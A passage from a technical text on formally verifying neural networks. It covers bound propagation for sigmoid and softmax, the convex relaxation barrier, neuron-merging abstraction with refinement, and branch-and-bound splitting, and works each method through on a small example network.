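Bound propagation also works for activation functions other than the ReLU. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is the logistic function from Pulina and Tacchella's network. It always increases with z, from 0 to 1, so its bounds over an interval are its values at the two endpoints. If z lies between −2 and 2, the sigmoid lies between about 0.119 and 0.881.

Zonotopes need two parallel lines around the curve. One way to find them is to take the curve's slope at each end of the range and use the smaller value, s. The curve is at least this steep everywhere in between, so σ(z) − s·z never decreases. Its lowest value is therefore at l and its highest at u. On the range from −2 to 2 this gives

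0.105·z + 0.329 ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.105·z + 0.671.

The lines are 0.342 apart, while the interval is 0.762 wide. Methods that allow the two lines to have different slopes can give even tighter bounds. Where the curve bends upwards, a straight line between its end points lies above it and a tangent lies below it; the positions are reversed where it bends downwards. If the range includes both kinds of bend, the verifier can use a line that passes through one end point and is tangent to the curve elsewhere.

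Softmax is harder because it has several inputs. It turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In the road-sign example from the previous section, the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. If these are the only signs and the verifier bounds each step of the softmax separately, the exponential for "stop" lies between 2.7 and 20.1, and the sum between 10.1 and 74.7. The probability of "stop" then appears to lie between 0.04 and 1.99, although no probability can exceed 1.

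The cause is again a shared input, since the score for "stop" affects both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Dividing both by the exponential for "stop" gives an equivalent formula:

probability of "stop" = 1/(1 + e^(yield − stop))

The difference between the scores lies between −1 and 3, so the probability lies between 0.05 and 0.73. This range is exact.

A verifier can usually leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier and compare the scores directly, because the class with the highest score also gets the highest probability. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, also use softmax in the middle of the network, where the verifier has to bound it. Multi-norm zonotopes have special rules for softmax and for the products of neuron values that transformers also compute.

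### The convex relaxation barrier

For the small network, none of the methods that track shared inputs gets a tighter bound than y ≤ 3, because 0.5·z + 1 is already the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU between −2 and 2. A verifier can instead keep both lower lines, 0 and z, which form a triangle with the upper line. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU, where convex means that the region contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The triangle relaxation replaces every unstable ReLU with such a triangle and uses linear programming to find the tightest bound the triangles allow.

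It still gives y ≤ 3, and no other convex region for a single ReLU can give a tighter bound. At the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons receive 1 and should output 1. The graph of the ReLU contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so any convex region containing the graph must also contain (1, 1.5), which lies on the segment between those points. Such a region therefore allows each neuron to output 1.5, which makes the total 3.

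Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many verifiers, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, cannot compute tighter bounds than those given by the best convex relaxation of each activation function separately. The same limit applies to methods that solve the dual problem, a companion optimisation problem in which every valid solution gives a sound bound.

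Salman and colleagues then measured how much the barrier matters. They solved the triangle relaxation exactly for various networks, which took a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows some results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that recognise handwritten digits. The true error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong, either unchanged or after some allowed change to the pixels. The table gives a range where the exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on some images.

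| Training | Allowed change per pixel | True error | Proven limit, triangle relaxation | Proven limit, faster linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On deliberately misleading images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To minimise a proven bound on the error | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first two rows, the triangle relaxation lowers the proven limit by about 10 percentage points, but it remains at least 17 points above the true error. The barrier is therefore a serious problem for these networks, and faster ways to solve the same relaxation wouldn't remove it. In the last row the gap is less than 3 points, because the training favoured networks that are easy to bound. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier may matter little if people train networks for verification.

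The error seems to have several sources. Every unstable neuron adds some, and the relaxation treats the incoming values of neurons in the same layer as if they could vary independently. The errors also build up from layer to layer. If the small network had another neuron, ReLU(y − 2.5), that neuron would always output 0, because y never exceeds 2. But a verifier that has only the bound y ≤ 3 must treat the neuron as unstable and allow outputs up to 0.5.

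### Relaxing several values together

One way past the barrier is to bound a ReLU in terms of all the neuron's inputs instead of their weighted sum alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a relaxation of this type. For the small network, the extra bounds include

- h1 ≤ 1 + x2
- h2 ≤ 1 − x2

The first is true because h1 is either 0 or x1 + x2, and neither exceeds 1 + x2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The second holds for the same reason. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, so this relaxation proves y ≤ 2.5 even though it still treats one neuron at a time. In experiments on a standard set of networks, a fast algorithm based on such bounds outperformed the best possible method within the barrier. A verifier can't use all the possible bounds, because their number usually grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

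Another approach is to relax several neurons together. In the small network, z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so the incoming values can never add up to more than 2. They can't both be 2, which is the case that separate relaxations fail to exclude. The four corners of the input region give these values:

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
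| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

At every corner, h1 + h2 equals 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 1. A sum of ReLUs is convex, so it can't exceed this linear function anywhere between the corners. This gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and 2 is again the exact maximum. The separate relaxations gave the bound 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 2, which is higher by 1 everywhere.

A real layer has too many neurons to relax all at once. Multi-neuron verifiers, which first appeared in 2019, divide them into small overlapping groups, relax each group jointly and combine the constraints. Using larger groups, or more of them, gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

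The relaxation of a whole layer is exact for the small network because it has only one hidden layer and its output is a simple sum. With more layers, it can fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

- u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

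and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but it can never produce (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1). At that point the output would be 0, while the real network's output is never below 1. A verifier that treats one layer at a time therefore can't prove any lower limit above 0, even if it relaxes all the neurons of each layer together.

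Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. The problem remains even if the verifier relaxes any fixed number of layers together, and it also affects networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Dividing the input region into convex pieces and relaxing each one separately can remove the error. Relaxing several neurons jointly can require fewer pieces than relaxing each neuron individually.

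### Whether a different network would be easier to bound

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds. Take a function of one input that is 0 below 0, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. One network computes it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 2, the two ReLUs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1, so intervals give −1 to 2 for the difference. Another network computes the same function as

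1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

Here intervals give 0 to 2 for the inner ReLU's output, −1 to 1 for the outer ReLU's input, and 0 to 1 for the result, which is exact. The input appears only once in this version, so intervals lose no relationship between neurons' values.

This raises the question of whether every function has some network that a given method can bound exactly on every input range. Baader and colleagues answered it for several methods. The table shows their results and earlier ones for functions of one input made of straight pieces. A monotone function never switches between rising and falling, and a convex function only bends upwards.

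| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All such functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open in 2023 |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | yes | yes | yes |

Intervals can overestimate a network's output range. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, but intervals give the range 0 to 2. An earlier theorem shows that no other ReLU network for |x| would make intervals exact.

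With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation gives loose bounds for some very simple functions. The larger of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). If both lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function avoids such loose bounds. Their theorem doesn't cover relaxations that use all of a neuron's inputs. Such a relaxation can use the fact that ReLU(a − b) is at most 1 − b here, and adding b gives an upper limit of exactly 1.

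Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, extended the negative results for intervals to classification. They considered points on a line with alternating labels and a distance of 2 between neighbours. For three points, there is no ReLU network of any shape for which intervals can prove correct classification right up to the borders between the classes. For networks with one hidden layer, an interval proof can be impossible even if the regions around the points are well separated. For example, it is impossible for nine points even if it only has to cover inputs within 0.5 of each point. A network with one hidden layer can still always classify all these inputs correctly.

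These results seem to conflict with a theorem that Baader and other colleagues proved in 2020. It states that for any continuous function and any allowed error, there is a ReLU network whose outputs and interval bounds are both within that error. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) addresses the same subject for networks that use the rounded arithmetic of real computers.

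Both theorems can be true because the 2020 theorem allows a small error, and near the border between two classes even a tiny error can change the predicted class. The impossibility result for three points requires proofs arbitrarily close to that border. Mirman and colleagues argue that their results explain why networks with provable guarantees are much less accurate than ordinary ones. These results may be part of the explanation, but they concern artificial points on a line and don't show how much accuracy a real image classifier has to lose.

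Mao and colleagues prove that a verifier can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact by adding carefully chosen ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged. The number of extra neurons grows only polynomially, but each relaxation of a whole layer can still require a great deal of computation.

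## Replacing the network with a smaller one by merging neurons

This method merges neurons to produce a much smaller network, which is then given to an ordinary verifier. The smaller network must be an over-approximation, meaning that its output is never lower than the original's for the same input. Bound propagation, by contrast, keeps every neuron and simplifies the values that pass through the network.

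Elboher and colleagues developed the first method that merges neurons in this way and splits them again when the result is too coarse. It starts from a query with one output y and the unwanted condition y > c. Before merging neurons, it rewrites the network so that increasing the value of any hidden neuron can only move the output in one known direction.

### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

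In most networks, raising the value of a hidden neuron raises the output through some connections and lowers it through others. The method separates these effects by replacing the neuron with several copies and dividing its outgoing connections among them. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it computes the same value as the original neuron.

Two labels determine which copy gets which connection. A neuron is "pos" if all its outgoing weights are positive and "neg" if they are all negative. It is "inc" if increasing its value increases the network's output, and "dec" if decreasing its value increases the output. The output neuron is inc by definition, and the method works backwards from that neuron, one layer at a time.

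Suppose a neuron has three outgoing connections: weight 3 to an inc neuron A, weight 5 to a dec neuron B, and weight −2 to an inc neuron C. It needs three copies:

- The copy connected to A is pos and inc, because raising it raises A, which raises the output.
- The copy connected to B is pos and dec, because raising it raises B, which lowers the output.
- The copy connected to C is neg and dec, because raising it lowers C, which lowers the output.

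The two labels allow four combinations, so no neuron needs more than four copies. The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network become at most 1,200. The larger network computes exactly the same function as the original.

### Merging neurons of one class

The method can merge any two neurons that are in the same layer and have the same two labels. It adds their outgoing weights. For each incoming connection, it takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons are inc and the smaller if they are dec.

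| Class | Outgoing connections | Incoming weight after merging | Effect on the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pos, inc | positive, to inc neurons | larger of the two | raises inc neurons |
| neg, inc | negative, to dec neurons | larger of the two | lowers dec neurons |
| pos, dec | positive, to dec neurons | smaller of the two | lowers dec neurons |
| neg, dec | negative, to inc neurons | smaller of the two | raises inc neurons |

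Every effect in the last column can only push the output up. For two neurons that are pos and inc, the proof has four steps:

1. Let u be a value that enters both neurons, with weights w and w′. If u is not negative, then max(w, w′)·u is at least as large as both w·u and w′·u.
2. Adding over all incoming values, the merged neuron receives at least as much as either original neuron. The ReLU never decreases, so the merged neuron's output m is at least as large as the original outputs h and h′.
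3. The outgoing weights p and p′ to any neuron in the next layer are not negative, so (p + p′)·m ≥ p·h + p′·h′.
4. The next neuron is inc, so raising it cannot lower the network's output.

The other three cases work the same way. Because no merge can lower the output, the method can repeat the step until each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one for each class. An ACAS Xu network then has at most 24 hidden neurons.

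Elboher and colleagues illustrate merging with three neurons that are all pos and inc. They receive the values x1 and x2, which come from an earlier ReLU layer:

- v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2)
- v2 = ReLU(4·x1 − x2)
- v3 = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2)

The outgoing weights of v1 and v2 add up to 8, and the outgoing weight of v3 is 4. Merging v1 and v2 gives a neuron with incoming weights max(1, 4) = 4 and max(−2, −1) = −1, so the output becomes

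8·ReLU(4·x1 − x2) + 4·ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2).

Merging this neuron with v3 leaves the incoming weights at 4 and −1, because both are larger than v3's weights. The outgoing weight becomes 8 + 4 = 12:

12·ReLU(4·x1 − x2).

When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the first merge gives an output of 40 and the second gives 48. The real output is below 40, because v1 is only 1 for this input but the merged neuron treats it as 4.

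### Negative inputs make the rule unsound

Step 1 of the proof fails if u is negative, because the larger weight then gives the smaller product. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, but the first hidden layer receives the network's own inputs, which may be. Elboher and colleagues mention the nonnegativity condition in the caption to their three-neuron example, but they state their general lemma for every input.

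Merging neurons can produce a false proof, as the small network from the first section shows. Both h1 and h2 have an outgoing weight of 1, so they are pos and inc. Their incoming weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the merging rule gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). For inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −1 and −0.5, the merged network never exceeds 1, which seems to prove y ≤ 1.5. But the real network outputs 2 at (1, −1).

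Shifting the inputs solves the problem. Let a1 = x1 + 1 and a2 = x2 + 1, which both lie between 0 and 2 when x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons become

- h1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 2)
- h2 = ReLU(a1 − a2)

A bias works like a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so the merged neuron takes the larger bias, which is 0. The merged network is 2·ReLU(a1 + a2). This is now a sound over-approximation, but its maximum is 8. The true maximum is 2, and even interval analysis gives an upper bound of 4. Merging therefore proves neither y ≤ 3.5 nor y ≤ 2.5. It works badly here because the two neurons respond to x2 in opposite ways, and there are no other neurons to merge instead.

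### Splitting neurons again after a false alarm

When the merged network violates the property, the method follows a procedure called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for verifying other kinds of systems:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
2. Ask a verifier whether the small network can violate the property. If it cannot, stop, because the property holds.
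3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, test it on the original network, and stop if it is real.
4. If it is spurious, split a merged neuron into two and go back to step 2.

The output of the new network in step 4 is never higher than it was before the split and never lower than the original network's output.

The method chooses which neuron to split off by scoring how much merging has distorted each original neuron. It multiplies the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value at the counterexample, and the largest product is the neuron's score. Suppose the spurious counterexample in the three-neuron example is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where the merged neuron has the value 4. For v1, merging raised both the weight on x1 and the neuron's value from 1 to 4, so the score is 3·3 = 9. The score of v3 is 2·2 = 4, and v2 scores 0 because its weights have not changed, so the method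 separates v1 from the other two. After this split, the output at this input still exceeds the real one by 8 because of v3, so another split may be necessary.

The procedure always terminates if the verifier does. All the merging happens in step 1, and each later round undoes part of it. After finitely many rounds, no merged neurons are left and the network computes the same function as the original, so no counterexample can be spurious. A complete verifier therefore remains complete when used in this procedure. In the worst case, though, it has to solve many queries, the last about a network with up to four times as many hidden neurons as the original. That can take longer than verifying the original directly.

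### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex. They first compared two ways to start. One merges as many neurons as possible. The other merges neurons with similar incoming weights first, checks a sample of inputs after each merge, and stops when one violates the property. In the example above, it would begin with v1 and v3, whose weights differ by only 1. The first approach was better in almost every case, although they had expected the second to be faster.

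They then compared this version with Marabou alone, allowing up to 20 hours per query. In the first set of queries, they checked two properties of each of the 45 networks. In the second, they checked 20 inputs per network to see whether small changes to an input could make the second-best advisory overtake the best one.

| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
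| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. On the property queries, the merged networks averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in the original networks, counting inputs and outputs. They can be larger because the method first splits the 300 hidden neurons into as many as 1,200, then merges these into at most 24 and adds neurons back after each spurious counterexample. Most of the copies stayed merged, which Elboher and colleagues think is why these networks were still much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of networks also showed that the number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty.

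For the robustness queries, however, Elboher and colleagues chose inputs for which the best advisory scored much lower than the second-best, so many of the properties probably held by a wide margin. A coarse network is enough to prove such a property, which explains the small average size and the very short median time. But the averages leave out the 95 queries that the merging version did not solve, and Marabou without merging solved at least 88 of those. When the first few networks are too coarse, the procedure can use up its 20 hours on refinement, even if Marabou would have solved the original query in that time.

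### Freezing neurons to constants

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) reduced this risk in *Abstraction and Refinement* with a tool called NARv. It makes at most two copies of each neuron instead of four, because it uses only the labels inc and dec. In the earlier example, the inc copy keeps the connection to A, and a single dec copy keeps the connections to B and C. Merging is still safe because, for each neuron in the next layer, the weights from all inc neurons have the same sign, and so do the weights from all dec neurons.

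NARv can also remove a neuron by freezing it, which means replacing it with a constant. For an inc neuron, the constant is the highest value the neuron can reach in the input region, and for a dec neuron it is the lowest. The tool then adds this constant to the biases of the next layer. Freezing can be more accurate than merging when the neurons to be merged have very different weights. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the original network outputs 5 for a certain input. Merging two neurons raises the output to 15, but freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

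For the small network, freezing h1 at its upper limit of 2 gives 2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which never exceeds 4. That is half the limit from merging, and freezing doesn't require shifted inputs. But it does need limits on each neuron's value, so the tool has to run a form of bound propagation first. At each step NARv picks the neuron with the lowest estimated value, then merges or freezes it, depending on which seems to lose less accuracy.

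The order of these steps affects the resulting network. Suppose two neurons in one layer connect to two in the next, all of them inc. The first neuron's outgoing weights are 1 and 0, and the second's are 0 and 1. If the tool merges the earlier pair first, the weights add up to 1 and 1, and merging the later pair then gives max(1, 1) = 1. If it merges the later pair first, it takes the maxima and then adds them, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Both networks are sound, but Liu and colleagues show that undoing steps in an arbitrary order can produce one that is not an over-approximation. NARv therefore undoes a step only when no other remaining step depends on it.

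They tested NARv with Marabou on two networks, one with 512 hidden neurons for handwritten digits and one with 600 for small colour photographs. The table shows how many robustness queries each version solved within ten hours. The average times count each unsolved query as 36,000 seconds.

| Network | Allowed change per pixel | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with NARv | Average time, Marabou alone | Average time with NARv |
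|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.02 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 60 s | 100 s |
| Digits | 0.03 | 22 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 7,085 s | 972 s |
| Digits | 0.05 | 7 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 28,465 s | 8,057 s |
| Photographs | 0.001 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8,824 s | 1,582 s |
| Photographs | 0.003 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 36,000 s | 15,242 s |

NARv only added work on the easiest queries. On the hardest ones, its average time combines quick proofs with timeouts. In the last row, the five unsolved queries account for 180,000 of the roughly 182,900 seconds in total, so the seven solved ones averaged about seven minutes. This resembles the ACAS Xu results, where either a coarse network was enough and the proof was quick, or refinement ran until the time limit.

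Liu and colleagues also compared NARv with the older method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four sizes of input change, with a limit of one hour per query. For the smallest change, all versions solved between 884 and 892 queries. For the largest, NARv solved 886, while the older method solved 327 when it stopped merging early and 233 when it merged everything. The older method's final networks had on average 884 and 684 hidden neurons respectively, more than the original network's 300, while NARv's had 229. Stopping early gave better results than merging everything at all four sizes, the opposite of what Elboher and colleagues had found. The best starting point may therefore depend on the queries and the time limit.

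### Raising the threshold

Another way to avoid spurious counterexamples is to change the property along with the network. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that has one input x between 20 and 21 and computes

y = 3·ReLU(10·x) + 4·ReLU(x).

Its output lies between 680 and 714, so the property y ≤ 800 holds. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10·x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470 and violates the property for every input. But the merged output always exceeds the real one by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686. If the real output were above 800, the merged output would be above 800 + 686 = 1,486. The merged output is never above 1,470, so the property holds.

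Their tool, CEGARETTE, finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and digit networks, while the original merging method finished 1,618. On one of the three digit networks, CEGARETTE finished fewer than the original method. Cohen and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to the raised threshold, but the arithmetic in the example suggests another explanation, because the limit of 714 on the original network already proves y ≤ 800 without any merged network.

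The same is true whenever the raised threshold leads to a proof. Let U be the computed upper limit on the original output and L the computed lower limit on the merged output. The tool raises the threshold from c to c + L − U. Since the merged output is never below L, it can stay within the new threshold only if

L ≤ c + L − U, which means U ≤ c.

But if U ≤ c, bound propagation on the original network has already proved the property. In the experiments, CEGARETTE with simple interval bounds finished 397 of the ACAS Xu queries, as many as the original method. With a tighter form of bound propagation, it finished 851. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from computing good bounds on the original network before merging neurons.

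### Reusing earlier work

After a refinement, the verifier normally starts over, even though the new network is almost the same as the last. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) shows how to reuse some of the earlier results. Marabou searches by separately examining the case where a neuron is active (it passes its value on) and the case where it is inactive (it outputs zero).

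Suppose the verifier shows that the merged network cannot violate the property while a merged inc neuron is active. The next refinement splits this neuron into v1 and v2. If both receive a positive value, the merged neuron would have too, because its incoming weights are at least as large. Since the refined network also never outputs more than the merged one, it can't violate the property while v1 and v2 are both active, and the verifier can skip that case. The rule applies only under strict conditions, including that the verifier made the same assumptions about the earlier layers in both searches and has already fixed the state of every neuron in the later layers.

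The resulting tool, AR4, timed out on 102 of 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 125 for the same method without reuse. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. The average search went through 5.6 cases with reuse and 7.2 without, so there was little repeated work to save, and the extra bookkeeping used almost 10% of the running time. The approach also requires changes to the verifier, whereas the basic procedure works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

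Results from different papers are hard to compare. With a limit of two hours per query, the original merging method timed out on 116 of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries in the tests of AR4, but on 501 of about 900 in the tests of CEGARETTE, which used the same time limit and the same model of processor. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the tools ran under the same conditions.

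### Ranges, clusters and similar bounds

Other methods merge neurons without sorting them by their effect on the output. In 2019 Prabhakar and Afzal proposed networks whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers, so that a merged neuron's weights cover those of all the neurons it replaces. In the small network, a merged neuron would have the weight 1 for x1 and a range from −1 to 1 for x2. Counting this neuron twice gives an upper limit of 2·ReLU(x1 + |x2|), which is at most 4 and still holds for negative inputs. According to *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), the method chooses the neurons to merge at random and was tested only on the ACAS Xu networks.

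DeepAbstract merges neurons that behave similarly. It records each neuron's outputs on a set of sample inputs and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group neurons with similar outputs. It then keeps one neuron from each group, leaves its incoming weights unchanged, and gives it the sum of the group's outgoing weights. It also searches for the smallest number of groups each layer can have without the network's accuracy falling below a chosen level.

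The merged network is close to the original on the samples, but it is not an over-approximation. For example, h1 and h2 are identical whenever x2 is 0. If all the samples have x2 = 0, the method merges the two neurons and keeps h1, which gives 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). This matches the original on every sample, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 at (1, 1) and 0 instead of 2 at (1, −1).

Ashok and colleagues prove a limit on the error that merging introduces, computed layer by layer from the distance between each neuron and its representative. The limit applies only to the sampled inputs. A second theorem covers slightly changed inputs, but it compares the merged network at the changed input with the original network at the unchanged one, so it does not limit how the original network responds to the change. Transferring a proof from the merged network to the original requires knowing how far each neuron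 can differ from its representative throughout the input region. Ashok and colleagues transferred robustness proofs from DeepPoly this way, provided that the neurons in each group were similar enough. If the merged network is used in place of the original, a proof about the merged network is enough. For some networks, merging reduced verification times from thousands of seconds to hundreds.

Ladner and Althoff, by contrast, use limits that hold for the whole input region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes Ladner and Althoff's method as part of a proposal for machine-checkable proofs about merged networks. The method uses intervals to compute a range for every neuron in a layer, then removes groups of neurons with similar ranges. In the next layer, each bias becomes a range wide enough to include anything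 the removed neurons could have contributed. The merged network outputs a set of values that always contains the original network's output.

Removing both hidden neurons of the small network in this way gives only the range from 0 to 4, the same range that ordinary intervals give. In a large network, much less precision can be lost, because a neuron whose value hardly changes within the region adds little width to the next layer's biases. The method also works for activation functions other than the ReLU. But the ranges depend on the input region, so each query needs its own merged network, whereas Elboher and colleagues' original rule produces a network that depends only on the weights and can be reused for many queries.

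Most of this work concerns fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives values from the whole previous layer. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Liu and colleagues note that one can rewrite such a network as a fully connected one, though this ignores its regular structure. They cite 2022 work by Ostrovsky and colleagues as evidence that abstraction can use that structure directly. Recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, were still an open problem for their approach.

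### Whether leading verifiers use merging

Merging does not seem to be an important technique in the strongest verifiers of 2026. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of all 13 tools in that year's competition, and none mentions merging neurons. Most describe bound propagation or a similar way to enclose the network's possible values, and many combine it with splitting the query into cases. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, uses linear bounds, zonotopes and case splitting, and PyRAT, in third place, relies mainly on zonotopes. CORA came sixth, and its developers' toolbox includes Ladner and Althoff's merging method, but the competition entry lists only zonotopes, splitting and a way to narrow down the set of unsafe inputs. Marabou did not take part. The descriptions are short and may leave out details, so some tools may still merge neurons.

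One likely reason is that the original merging rule chooses the same weights whether the input region is large or small, even though a small region makes many queries easy. The verifier can still use the region when it examines the merged network, but a small region does not remove the error that merging has added. Ladner and Althoff's method and freezing both avoid this problem, but they need bound propagation first.

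The published speed-ups are also relative to particular verifiers. Liu and colleagues tested NARv only with Marabou and Planet, two complete verifiers that rely on computationally intensive solvers, and left combinations with faster, bound-based methods for future work. A smaller network saves less time for a verifier that can bound thousands of neurons in parallel on a graphics processor. Liu and colleagues' test networks had at most 600 hidden neurons, while the largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights and biases.

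## Splitting the problem when the bounds are too loose

Linear bounds give an upper limit of 3 on the small network's output, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. A verifier can split the query into cases and bound each one separately. Branch and bound does this repeatedly, splitting only the cases whose bounds are still too loose.

### Proving y ≤ 2.5 in three cases

A good place to split is the crease of a ReLU, where its incoming value is 0. On either side of the crease the neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. For the small network the proof has five steps:

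1. Over the whole input region, y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. This is not enough, so the verifier splits on x1 + x2.
2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, which is at most 2. This case is closed.
3. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2 and y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. At (1, 1) this is still 3, so the verifier splits again, on x1 − x2.
4. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Closed.
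5. If both are at least 0, then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2. Closed.

The three closed cases cover every input, so the property holds. Checking every combination of neuron states would have taken four cases, but the verifier needed only three because the bound in step 2 was tight enough while h2 was still relaxed.

The saving can be much larger in a real network. If a case closes while 20 neurons are still unstable, the verifier avoids up to a million smaller cases. Better bounds close cases earlier, so there are fewer to check. The joint relaxation of h1 and h2 gives y ≤ 2 at the start and needs no splits, whereas intervals still give only y ≤ 4 in step 5.

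### The general procedure

For a ReLU network, branch and bound works as follows:

1. Compute a bound on the output for the whole input region. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which the neuron is active and one in which it is inactive.
3. Bound both subproblems, and discard any whose bound proves the property.
4. If a subproblem's bound is too loose, run the real network on the input that the relaxation suggests as a violation. If the violation is real, stop.
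5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining subproblems until none are left or time runs out.

The procedure must end because each split fixes one more neuron. Once all the neurons are fixed, the subproblem is linear, and an exact bound either proves the property for that subproblem or yields a counterexample. The verifier α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample with a fast attack, then tries a proof without splitting, and splits only if both fail.

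### Choosing the next neuron

A bad early split can add a lot of computation, because the verifier may have to repeat the same work in both halves. BaBSR (2020) uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB, 2021) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds after each split, and chooses the split that improves them most.

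In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try splits two levels deep before choosing one, but only near the start of the search. In the verifier Marabou, they score a split by how many other neurons it stabilises. If it stabilises *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other, the score is *a*·*b*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Five in each half gives 2.3, while nine in one half and one in the other gives 0.8, because the half with one stabilised neuron would remain almost as hard as before.

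On one set of 235 queries, this raised the number that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. On networks for handwritten digits, Marabou solved between 3 fewer and 11 more queries out of 500. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved one extra query on each of two image benchmarks and none on the other four, but it made proofs that needed splitting about 15 to 24% faster on average. The extra calculations save time only on hard queries. One easy query took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

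Another approach is to use the spurious counterexample to choose which neuron to split. In step 3 of the small proof, the bound of 3 occurs at (1, 1). There h2 receives 0 and should output 0, but its upper line allows 1. This accounts for the whole error, so h2 is the neuron to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes this rule for larger networks, on the grounds that a neuron with a large average error may have little to do with the failed proof.

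The order in which the verifier examines the open subproblems can also matter, and *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) concentrates on it. An order that reaches a counterexample early can end the search quickly when the property is false, but if the property holds, the verifier has to close every subproblem regardless of order.

### Splitting the inputs instead

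A verifier can also divide the input region itself. For the small network, it could cut the range of x1 at 0 and then cut the upper half again at 0.5. With new linear bounds for each piece, the limits on y are:

| Range of x1 | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
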